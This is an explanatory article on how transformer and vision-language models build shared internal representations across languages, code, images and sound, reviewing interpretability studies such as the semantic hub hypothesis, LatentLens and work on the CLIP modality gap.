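# How Neural Networks Build Shared Internal Representations from Different Kinds of Input

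## What an internal representation is, and three meanings of "coherent"

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training runs the network on example data and changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. When the network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers at intermediate stages before it produces an output. Each of these lists, or vectors, is an internal representation, also called a hidden state.

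Many current networks accept several kinds of input, such as English and Chinese text, Python code, arithmetic, photographs and recorded sound. Some of these inputs can mean the same thing, or nearly the same, while having nothing in common on the surface. Researchers have asked whether a single network develops similar internal representations of such inputs, how that happens, and what would follow if it did. Calling such a network "coherent" can mean any of three different claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

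### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most of the research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The string "5+3" might give three tokens, and so might "five plus three". The model then looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each token. These vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

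A stack of layers then changes the vectors. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the position's vector. In "5+3", attention carries information about the 5 to the position of the 3. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each on a small slice of the vector, often 64 or 128 dimensions. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

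Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Both add their result to it, so that a running total builds up at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. If h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The state at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added since. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares each stream to an addressable memory, with one stream per token position. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a state can hold information that no later layer uses. This is much of the reason these vectors are hard to interpret.

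After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by the unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one, which gives a probability for each possible next token.

A vector with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and both distance and direction in that space can carry meaning. Nearness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Raw similarity values are hard to interpret in high-dimensional spaces, so Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, test whether the state for one input is closer to the state for its equivalent than to the state for an unrelated input.

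According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ. The projection of a state onto φ would then measure how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the state would push the model's output towards the concept. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a useful approximation rather than a law, since some concepts occupy curved shapes or several interacting subspaces.

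The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that you could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So two models can arrange the same items in the same pattern even if none of their coordinates match.

### One sum in three forms

Inputs can differ in language ("five plus three" and "cinq plus trois"), in notation ("five plus three" and "5+3"), or in modality, which is the medium (text, image, sound or video). The term "data type" covers all of these. The same sum can be given as "5+3", as "five plus three", or as a picture of five apples beside three apples. The picture is the loosest equivalent because it doesn't indicate addition and could equally illustrate fruit or the colour red.

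Wu and colleagues tested the two written forms using sums and products of small numbers, each written in numerals and in English. They compared every numeral version with every English version at every layer. The pairs fell into three groups: 1,123 exact translations, such as "5+3" and "five plus three"; 13,293 pairs with the same value but different wording, such as "5+3" and "two plus six"; and about 1.25 million pairs with different values. Exact translations had high similarity, but that alone means little, because the embedding of "5" already lies near the embedding of "five", and a crude average of the embeddings would show the same effect. The more interesting result is that differently worded expressions with the same value were more alike than expressions with different values, even when the numbers in them did not match.

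Unlike that arithmetic test, *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pictures to study how vision-language models handle the number of objects in an image. Its 10,800 synthetic images varied the number of objects independently of size and layout. Information about number appeared early in the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into vectors. However, differences in performance between models were associated mainly with the language model that received those vectors. It seems that a model can have the number available in its vectors without making good use of it.

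### Closeness, shared use and agreement

The first sense of coherence is closeness, which means that equivalent inputs produce nearby states within one model. Comparing the states for "5+3" and "five plus three" measures this. According to the semantic hub hypothesis, this closeness is greatest in a model's middle layers.

Shared use means that later layers treat equivalent inputs alike, so the same mechanism computes 8 from "5+3", "five plus three" and the apples.

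Representational agreement is the extent to which separate models arrange the same items in similar ways. For example, if two models agree closely and "5+3" has "6+2" and "4+4" as its nearest neighbours in one, it should have the same nearest neighbours in the other.

These properties don't always occur together. For example, two states can be close without shared use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the states for "5+3" and "five plus three" have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.99. They still differ by about 14% of that length. If the whole difference falls within the 64 dimensions that one attention head works on, that head receives quite different inputs in the two cases, and the model may handle the sums differently.

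Now suppose that each state is the sum of a value part, which has length 1 and is identical in both cases, and a format part, which has length 3 and is at right angles to everything else. The cosine similarity drops to 0.1, so the two states are not close. But if the layers that do the arithmetic respond only to the value part, they still use both states in the same way. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of vision-language models, examines the opposite arrangement, in which different internal machinery produces the same answer.

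Agreement between models is a separate property from closeness and shared use. Two models could each keep all the numeral sums in one region and all the English sums in another, far away, with separate machinery for each region. If the layout is the same in both models, they agree perfectly, though neither has closeness or shared use. Two other models could both place "5+3" right beside "five plus three" and process them alike, but still disagree about how to arrange the sums. The next neighbour would be "6+2" in a model that groups sums by value, and "5+4" in one that groups them by their first number.

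Real networks can show at least part of this separation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that networks could be similar in representation or in function without being similar in both. However, the range of possible representations was much narrower for networks that tolerate noise in their parameters. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, also warns that scores for representation and function need not correlate.

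*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues the opposite, that similar representations do guarantee similar function for every task that depends only on the input. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The guarantee follows if "similar representation" means similarity with respect to reconstructing the entire input, a very strong condition that neither a high cosine similarity nor a list of matching neighbours meets. The guarantee also covers only the information that the representations preserve, not what a given model's later layers do with it.

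### Probe, logit lens and intervention

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's states. The simplest probes are linear and predict g(Wh + b), where h is the state, W and b are the probe's parameters, and g turns the result into a category or a number. For example, a researcher might train a probe to recover the value 8 from the state at the end of "5+3", then test it on "five plus three" to see whether the model encodes the value in the same directions for both notations.

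A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract. Even this conclusion needs a control, because a flexible probe can succeed by memorising. One control is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. The difference, called selectivity, should be large if the property is present. Complex probes are the most suspect because they may compute the property themselves. Given the 5 and the 3, for example, a complex probe could learn to add them. Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Barez and colleagues also caution that a probe's failure doesn't show the property is absent, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for that probe.

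The logit lens needs no training. It takes a state h from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

p = softmax(W h),

where W is now the model's own unembedding matrix. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens at the top of the list are the words that the state is nearest to. Wu and colleagues applied the lens to unfinished equations such as "8=5+" and compared the probability of the numeral with that of the English word for the missing number. The two stayed about level until around layer 25, after which the numeral pulled ahead. The English word never clearly wins here. But it keeps pace through most of the model in a context where English would be the wrong thing to print, and that is odd enough to need explaining.

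The lens relies on the middle layers encoding things in roughly the same way as the last layer, which is not true of some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a separate learned correction for each layer. The lens is also limited to single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write may show up only as an ambiguous fragment. Even with the correction, the method describes what a state resembles but does not test its role in the computation.

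Researchers test that role with an intervention, which means changing the state while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. They may remove a direction, add one, or copy in part of the state from a different input. Wu and colleagues used equations such as "4=1+3". They took the difference between the model's states for "two" and "three" in English sentences and added it to the state at the equation's plus sign. If number words and numerals share a format, the model should write 2 instead of 3, then add 1 to keep the equation correct, giving "4=1+2+1". Across 846 sums, the strongest interventions produced this result more than 90% of the time.

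This is much better evidence of shared use than any similarity score, because a vector from English text had a specific, predicted effect on arithmetic in numerals. The repair is perhaps less impressive than it looks, since a competent model that had already written the 2 could add the "+1" just by reading its output so far.

Interventions can mislead as well. If the output stays the same after a researcher removes some information, the model may have a second copy elsewhere. An intervention can also push the model into states that no real input would produce. For example, in the post *The World Inside Neural Networks*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The model's states for different positions of the car lay along a curve. Moving a state along the curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted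 image, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images or made the car jump to another spot.

### A claim about the network, or about the world?

In the valley example, saying that the curve represents the car's position seems harmless. Goodfire goes much further, claiming that the internal geometry of neural networks in general reflects the structure of reality. This is a different kind of claim from closeness, shared use or agreement, which all describe how networks are organised.

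Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, notes that neuroscientists speak of representation wherever neural activity varies systematically with some feature of the world. He gives the example of someone looking at a natural scene on a computer screen. The primary visual cortex responds strongly, but that response alone doesn't show whether the region detects scenes, edges, complex images, or pictures on computer screens.

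Poldrack nonetheless concludes that anything that behaves intelligently in the world must have internal states that reflect the world's structure. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible levels each, so there are far more possible images of that size than atoms in the universe, and no system could memorise them all. This is a good reason to expect some such structure, but it does not identify which states have it or what any one of them is about. It also applies less obviously to a model that has only predicted text.

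Suppose a model's states for "5+3", "five plus three" and the apples lie close together, its later layers use them in the same way, and other models arrange them alike. The states might be about the number eight. They could just as well reflect the fact that people write "5+3" and "five plus three" in similar contexts and caption pictures of fruit with number words. To decide, we need an account of content, which explains what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another, and experiments whose results would differ depending on which explanation is right.

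## How images and sound enter a language model

A transformer can process vectors that don't come from a vocabulary. To give a language model the picture of five apples beside three, engineers have to turn the pixels into vectors of the right length. They often do this by connecting an existing image encoder to an existing language model and training only a small piece between them.

### From pixels to a joint sequence

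One version of the CLIP encoder accepts images 336 pixels square. Software cuts each image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. A linear map turns the 588 numbers in each patch (three colour values for each of 196 pixels) into a starting vector. The vision encoder is usually a transformer too. Its layers pass information between patches, so the output for a patch of apple skin also reflects the fruit around it. We label the outputs v₁ to v_T.

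These vectors usually have the wrong length for the language model, and the encoder's training gave it no reason to put them where that model could use them. The connector solves both problems. It is a small trained map, often a single matrix or a shallow MLP, that turns each v into a vector p of the same length as a token embedding. The language model then receives one sequence,

x = [p₁, …, p_T, e₁, …, e_n],

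where e₁ to e_n are the embeddings of the text tokens. Researchers call the p vectors visual tokens, although they need not match any entry in the vocabulary. From here on the same layers process every position, and the text positions can attend to the image positions before them.

Captions supply the training signal. In the basic set-up of Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, the model gets an image and an instruction and has to predict the caption one token at a time. The loss is

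L = −Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, image),

summed over the caption tokens yₜ, so it is large whenever the model gives the true next token a low probability. The error signal runs back through the language model to the connector, but only the connector's parameters change. Training therefore has to find vectors that an unmodified language model can already use. No term in this loss compares a visual token with a word, so any resemblance between them is a by-product.

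The arrangement takes little compute, but *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of multimodal design, points out that the encoder cannot adapt to what the language model needs. If the encoder has lost the number of apples in an image, no connector can recover it.

### Contrastive training and the gap it leaves

Many of these vision encoders come from contrastive training, which CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, made popular. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, with no shared parameters. Training takes a batch of N images with their captions and asks which caption belongs to which image. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, give the loss for image i as

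Lᵢ = −log [ exp(aᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ/τ) ],

where aᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. The full loss averages this over the batch and over both directions, image to caption and caption to image. The temperature τ controls how much small differences count. CLIP started at 0.07 and training lowered it to 0.01, where a lead of only 0.05 in similarity makes one caption about 148 times as probable as another.

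Image vectors fill one region of the space and text vectors another, even when the images and captions match. Liang and colleagues described this separation in 2022, and researchers now call it the modality gap. After Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs, the average image vector and the average text vector were 0.88 apart, in a space where every vector has length 1. A linear classifier distinguished image vectors from text vectors with 99.98% accuracy.

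Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap. Liang and colleagues attributed it to random initialisation, which puts each encoder's outputs in its own narrow cone, and to a loss that then keeps the cones apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs, insufficient training and information bias in the training data. Mager and colleagues tested whether the gap requires any difference between the media. They started two encoders from identical weights and gave them differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. The outputs still drifted 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, but were only 0.07 apart at 0.09.

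Their explanation is that the loss depends only on how much more similar the image is to the right caption than to the wrong ones. When the temperature τ is low and the encoders rank a wrong caption above the right one, the loss is roughly the difference between the two similarities divided by τ. Moving all the similarities closer to their average reduces this loss without improving the ranking, and this happens when the captions form a tight cluster some distance from the image.

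Whether the gap does any harm is less clear. Raising the temperature to 0.7 nearly removed it, but the share of images whose own caption ranked first fell from 75.8% to 49.7%. A gentler change, which mixed up the two modalities in 1% of the comparisons in a batch, cut the distance to 0.12 and left that share at 75.8%. So most of the gap seems unnecessary, and the higher temperature probably caused the drop in the first case. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but accuracy on new classification tasks did not follow the same pattern.

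Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, explain why removing the gap helps in some uses and hurts in others. In CLIP and a similar Google model, SigLIP, one direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image average and the text average. If β is a vector's coordinate along that direction and x⊥ and t⊥ are what remains of an image vector x and a text vector t, then

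x·t = x⊥·t⊥ + βₓβₜ.

When a system searches captions for a match to an image, the last term adds roughly the same amount to every candidate's score. The small differences between candidates are still useful, and subtracting the average offset lowered recall by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the system searches images and captions together, the term separates them by modality before meaning affects their order, and the same subtraction raised the ranking score by 0.132.

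This is close to the earlier invented case of a state with a value part and a larger format part. Images and captions can be far apart and still match up correctly, as long as the comparison mostly cancels the format. However, *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that the single direction given by the difference in averages explains most of the gap but leaves a further mismatch between the two distributions.

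### Training on mixed tokens from the start

Instead of joining finished networks, researchers can train one network on text and images together. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) call a design "early fusion" if it has almost no parameters reserved for one modality. In their version, a single linear layer maps raw image patches to vectors the same length as token embeddings, and one transformer does the rest of the processing. A "late fusion" design keeps a separate vision encoder before the transformer.

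They trained 457 models, with up to 4 billion active parameters, and found no inherent advantage for late fusion. Loss fell at almost the same rate in both designs as computing power increased, and early fusion did slightly better in small models. Both designs were trained from scratch, so the result is little evidence about pretrained encoders and language models. Some models also contained alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a learned rule that sent each token to one of them. The experts came to specialise in images or text without instruction, most strongly in the first and last layers. The middle layers were therefore more shared, as the semantic hub hypothesis would predict.

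Other designs turn images into discrete tokens. A separately trained tokenizer typically matches each patch's vector to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook and outputs that entry's number. *FuseLIP* (2025) adds these numbers to the text vocabulary and runs image and text tokens through one encoder as a single sequence.

When a model starts seeing images may matter more than the format they come in. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta's FAIR laboratory, compares models that see images from the beginning with models that get them later, and reports that early joint training worked better. When images arrived late, training changed the visual components less and the models relied on what they had already learned from text, an effect the paper calls "vision laziness". Adding text to a fixed amount of image data improved every measure of visual understanding, but adding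 image-understanding data to a fixed amount of text slightly lowered language scores.

"From the start" needs a qualification because the default models in that study received images through a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, which had already been trained on images paired with text. The paper reports the same trends in transfer between text and images for models that take raw pixels as input, so the encoder probably doesn't explain those trends.

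Sound can enter by either route. An audio encoder can feed a connector, as a vision encoder does, or a codec can turn short stretches of a recording into discrete codes. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* lists Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and EnCodec as such codecs, which developers train separately and then freeze. Krojer and colleagues tested their method only on images, but suggest applying it to speech.

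### What a visual token resembles

Until recently, most evidence suggested that language models represent images and text in similar ways only in their middle to late layers. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, trace this view mainly to two studies from 2025. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to visual tokens and could read the names of objects in late layers. Venhoff and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on text. These networks rewrite a state as a combination of a few learned features, and the study measured how well they reconstructed the states of images.

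The logit lens is poorly suited to this question. It can make an early state look like nonsense just because the state is not yet in output format. It also tends to return what the model would output next. In one example from Krojer and colleagues, an image contained the printed word "couch", and the logit lens returned "potato".

Krojer and colleagues compare visual tokens with words in context instead. Their method, LatentLens, runs about three million short image descriptions through the language model and stores vectors for the words at eight layers. It then finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to a given visual token. For a patch of a clock tower, it might return "clocks" from the description "stone tower with gold clocks".

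The researchers applied LatentLens to 15 vision-language models. They built nine of these by combining three language models with three vision encoders and training only the connector. The other six were existing systems. On average, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% when using the input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens.

GPT-5 judged whether each token was interpretable, using a generous rule. Given the patch and the five best words, it passed the token if at least one word named something in the patch, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 84.4% of 1,020 cases, with a Cohen's κ of 0.68 (κ measures agreement beyond chance), but the annotators were the researchers themselves. The stored words also came from descriptions of pictures, so they were likely to suit pictures. Chance matches can't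 account for most of the result, because after only 100 steps of connector training, the same procedure passed 12% of tokens in the one combination the researchers followed through training.

Individual models varied widely around this average. The existing system Molmo-7B-D reached 86%, while two larger ones, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, reached only 33% to 35%. Krojer and colleagues have no explanation for the weaker results in larger models.

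More surprisingly, visual tokens at the input of the language model mostly resembled text vectors from its middle layers, typically layer 8 or 16. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers had also trained the language model on images, the match was with layer 4. These figures are coarse because the researchers stored text from only eight layers, but the pattern is consistent. A sensible explanation is that a visual token already carries context from the vision encoder, while the embedding of "five" is the same in every sentence and the model needs several layers to add context to it. Visual tokens then change little inside the language model. In the models with frozen language models, they often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their own input state through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

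This offers a second reason why earlier methods missed the match. A tool that compares an image state only with text from the same layer will miss it if the nearest text is eight layers later. That may have affected the autoencoder results, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

One of the three encoders, DINOv2, learned from images without any text. Its visual tokens were just as interpretable as those of the other encoders. With the language model LLaMA3, 77% of them were interpretable, against 62% for SigLIP. So a connector trained on captions can place purely visual features close to suitable words. But this isn't enough for a good description, because the captions were worse with DINOv2, averaging 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8 with the text-trained encoders.

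The connector's structure matters less than the task it is trained on. In tests with one combination, a single matrix did as well as a three-layer MLP. But when the researchers trained the connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, interpretability fell by 34 percentage points. The resemblance to words seems to come from training on language, and not every working connector produces it. These results are evidence of closeness, but Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the neighbours they found affect what a model does.

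### Images made from words

Wybitul and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from a word to an image. They took the state for a word such as "Jupiter" at some layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, and subtracted the average state of 100 other words to isolate what was specific to that word. They then adjusted a plain grey image over 600 steps until its state at that layer pointed in the same direction. This kind of optimisation easily produces meaningless patterns that exploit quirks of one model. To discourage such patterns, the researchers built each image from coarse and fine components and repeatedly shifted it and added noise. Finally, they asked GPT-5, which had played no part in making the image, what it showed.

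At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons and 50% of the activities. These figures depend on hints such as "What animal is in the image if you had to guess?" Without hints, it reliably recognised only animals. The 70% for seasons is also less impressive because there are only four to choose from. GPT-5 failed to recognise famous people and nationalities at every layer. Some images showed the written word instead of a picture, and the researchers did not count how many. A match on one of these images shows that the model can read at layer 1, which is different from linking a planet's appearance to its name.

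Failure is hard to interpret with this method, because the optimisation may not have found a suitable image. Recognition collapsed at layers 15 and 20 in Gemma, but not in a second model, InternVL 3, which the researchers tested only on animals. A simpler check with photographs gave a similar result. In Gemma's early and late layers, the states for "apple" and "orange" were each closer to photographs of the matching fruit than to photographs of the other. In the middle layers, both states were closer to white noise than to photographs of either fruit. InternVL 3 did not show this anomaly.

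Although the two methods have different weaknesses, both find a correspondence at or near the input. The old view needs to be narrowed to a claim about when the content of an image takes a form the model can output as text. That does seem to happen late, and *Same Task, Different Circuits* links some errors on image questions to the delay.

### How text changes the states of an image

When an image comes before the question, the model represents the image the same way whatever the user asks, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. When the question comes first, its content can affect the representations at the image positions. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) studies this effect in Qwen 2.5 VL 7B and InternVL3 8B.

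The images contained a few coloured shapes, and the prompts asked how many were red, whether there was a circle, or what was to the left of the green square. A linear probe then predicted from an object's visual tokens whether the question was about that object. In Qwen, the probe's accuracy started near chance (50%) and peaked in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance in all layers when there was no text, or when the text described everything in the image or only absent objects. The prompt therefore has to make an object relevant to a task to produce the mark, and mentioning the object is not enough.

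The researchers then extracted the mark as a vector by subtracting an object's state when it was irrelevant from its state when it was relevant. Adding this vector to a blue cross could make the model count it among the green shapes. Adding vectors in this way succeeded about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for the other two tasks. Vectors from one task mostly worked in another, but those from the spatial task did not work for counting. Vectors from the artificial images also worked on photographs.

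A few layers after the mark appears, the features of the relevant object become stronger. A prompt about shape or colour strengthens the representation of that feature much more than the other. To see whether this affects the answer, Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's visual tokens from a chosen layer onwards. This weakened the model's preference for the correct colour or shape over the other object's, even when the freeze began in the last layers. The preference is a measure of confidence, so the result doesn't show that the answers themselves would change.

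Most of the evidence comes from simple shapes in two models, but it complicates any measurement of closeness. How close the picture of the apples is to "5+3" may depend on whether the preceding question was about number or colour.

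## The shared middle layers of a language model

Once a connector or an embedding table has turned an input into vectors, the same layers process every data type. Wu and colleagues propose the semantic hub hypothesis, in which early layers encode an input into a space that all data types share, middle layers compute in that space, and late layers express the result in whatever form the output needs. The representations of a Chinese sentence and its English translation would start apart, come together in the middle layers and separate again near the end. Alternatively, the layers could keep the data types apart, in separate regions with separate machinery.

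The term "hub" comes from neuroscience. In the hub-and-spoke model of the brain, which Patterson and colleagues described in 2007, regions specialised for vision, hearing and other senses connect to a common store of meaning in the anterior temporal lobe. In a transformer, the hub, if there is one, is a way of using the residual stream over a range of layers rather than a separate component.

### The two tests

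Let h(x) be the state at the last token of an input x, at some middle layer. The first test is whether

sim(h(x), h(y)) > sim(h(x), h(u)),

where y is the equivalent of x in another data type and u is an unrelated input of the same type as y. If x is an English sentence, y is its Chinese translation and u is some other Chinese sentence. Both comparisons cross from English to Chinese, so a constant gap between the two languages doesn't decide the result.

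The second test applies only to models with a dominant type of training data, which is usually English. Take the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to" as x. Let e(EN) be the output embedding of "write", meaning its row in the unembedding matrix, and let e(ZH) be the output embedding of the Chinese word for "write". The test is whether

sim(h(x), e(EN)) > sim(h(x), e(ZH)).

When similarity is measured by the dot product, this amounts to checking whether the logit lens gives "write" a higher probability than the Chinese word the model is about to print. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, because inputs can share a space that isn't close to the words of any particular language.

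For the first test, Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through four models. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a fairly balanced mix of languages. The internal representations of a sentence and its translation were more alike than those of mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers, and this was also true in BLOOM.

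For the second test, they took 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia, cut each one off before a word with a clear English translation, and gave them to Llama-3. In the early layers, the lens did no better than chance at identifying either the English or the Chinese word. From about layer 17 until layer 31, the states were substantially closer to the English word. They were closer to the Chinese word only at the very end.

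Wu and colleagues also estimated the overall language of the lens output, weighting every token in the vocabulary by how typical it is of each language. The middle layers of the Llama models looked English when processing Chinese, while those of Baichuan-2 looked Chinese when processing English. The middle layers therefore lean towards whichever language dominated training. BLOOM's middle layers showed no clear language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Since BLOOM still passed the first test, a shared space doesn't seem to need a dominant language.

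### Code, logic, pictures and sounds

Sentences rarely share words with their translations, but other equivalent inputs do share words, and this overlap alone can make their internal states look alike. The best control for this is an experiment with English sentences and formal descriptions of their meaning. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the description lists Eleanor as the seller and Evelyn as the recipient. Wu and colleagues took 2,233 sentences with two names and swapped the names in the descriptions, which made the descriptions wrong while keeping the same words. The states for the sentences were still closer to those for the correct descriptions than to those for the swapped ones, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

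The evidence from Python is more mixed. At 6,923 commas inside lists, Llama-2's middle-layer states were closer to the English word "and" than to the token that came next in the program. The model may process a list of numbers as it would an English list, but the comma alone might also produce the effect, because "and" so often follows a comma in English. A test on function arguments provides stronger evidence. An argument might have the name "end" in a function's definition and the value 10 in a particular program. At 540 such positions, the states in the early and middle layers were closer to the argument's name than to the actual expression, which they approached only in the final layers.

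For images, the researchers used 1,000 captioned photographs and two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon. In both models, the states for a photograph were closer to those for its own caption than to those for other captions. Chameleon's result is easier to interpret, because LLaVA receives images through a CLIP encoder that had already been trained contrastively to match images with captions. The researchers also compared patches of each image with the names of the objects in them. The patches matched the names in LLaVA, but in Chameleon they matched at only one middle layer, and that match was not statistically significant. These tests relied on the logit lens, which found far fewer interpretable visual tokens than LatentLens did, so they may understate the match.

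The audio experiment used the model SALMONN and 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking". Again, the matching pairs were closer than the mismatched ones in the middle layers.

### Changing one data type with vectors from another

To test for shared use as well as closeness, Wu and colleagues ran interventions on four kinds of input besides sums in numerals.

The first tried to change the tone of Spanish and Chinese text. The researchers subtracted the state for "Bad" from the state for "Good" at layer 17, multiplied the difference by five and added it near the start of a passage. They reversed the sign to make the text more negative. Vectors made from English words worked about as well as vectors made from words in the language of the text, and sometimes better. In Llama-2, for instance, the English vector lowered the average sentiment score of Spanish continuations from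 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish vector lowered it only to 0.143.

For code, they looked at Python's "range" function, which can take one argument (where to stop) or two (where to start and stop). They found 159 calls with a single argument and added the output embedding of "start" minus that of "end" at the opening parenthesis. Llama-2 then wrote the two-argument version, beginning with 0, in up to 67% of cases. The added vector favoured the word "start", but the model wrote "0", the correct way to express a start there, so the vector did more than make the model output the word "start".

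The intervention on images was cruder. The researchers gave Chameleon a picture with two colours and replaced the states at the patches of one colour with a vector made from the word for a third colour. They counted a success only if the model named both the new colour and the untouched one, which rules out a general bias towards the inserted word. Across 48 cases, the success rate exceeded 80% at the best layers. However, the model may simply have processed the inserted vector as a word, since the replacement continued through every later layer.

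The audio experiment avoids part of this problem because the answer to its question isn't the inserted word. SALMONN received audio of an animal and had to answer whether the animal was a mammal. Adding the vector for a non-mammal's name and subtracting the vector for the real animal's name made "yes" less likely, and the reverse change made it more likely.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that later layers can use an English vector at a position that holds a numeral, a parenthesis or a sound. They are weaker evidence that the layers normally do this, because the researchers chose the strength of most of these vectors, and a strong enough vector may cause processing that seldom occurs with ordinary input.

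### Does the model think in English?

One simple interpretation of the logit lens results is that the model translates Chinese into English, processes it in English and translates the answer back. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined this idea in Llama-2, whose training data was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, before Wu and colleagues extended the work to other data types. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left its translation blank. In the first half of the layers, the lens showed neither "flower" nor the Chinese word. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, and the Chinese word became more probable only near the end.

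Even so, Wendler and colleagues don't think the model translates into English, mainly because output words account for little of a middle-layer state. They measured how close the states were to the output embeddings, on a scale where a typical token's own embedding scores 100%. In the largest Llama-2, which has 80 layers, the score stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%, just as the prediction switched to Chinese. Much of the state therefore points in directions that the lens can't detect, and these may carry context, the target language or intermediate results.

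They propose that the middle layers hold concepts, and that English words happen to lie closer to those concepts than Chinese words do. An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the same lens readings. Suppose the output embedding of "flower" has 2 units along a direction for the concept and none along a direction for Chinese output, while the embedding of the Chinese word has 1 unit along the concept direction and 2 along the Chinese direction. A middle-layer state with only 3 units of the concept gives "flower" a score of 6 and the Chinese word a score of 3, which makes "flower" about 20 times as probable. If later layers add 3 units in the Chinese direction, the scores become 6 and 9 and the odds reverse, so the lens readings change from English to Chinese without the model translating anything.

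Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English. They had four models generate 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the lens output at intermediate layers. It often did for nouns and verbs, but in two of the four models it was much less likely to appear for words such as "the" and "of". For Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Words with the same spelling in both languages inflate the figures for Dutch, French and German, but hardly affect Mandarin. Aya, which was trained on 23 languages, far more than the others, depended least on English.

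These percentages come from the logit lens, so the concept account can explain them just as well. The steering experiments in the same study are harder for that account to explain. Schut and colleagues tried to make the models write about a chosen topic in a chosen language, and vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in the target language. They argue that if the models used a universal space, vectors from all languages would work about equally well. But models have seen far more English, so English sentences may give cleaner estimates of the same concept.

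Another of their experiments suggests a shared space. They mixed the states for "the capital of Canada" and its Dutch translation in varying proportions. Accuracy stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, as you would expect if each state is roughly the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language.

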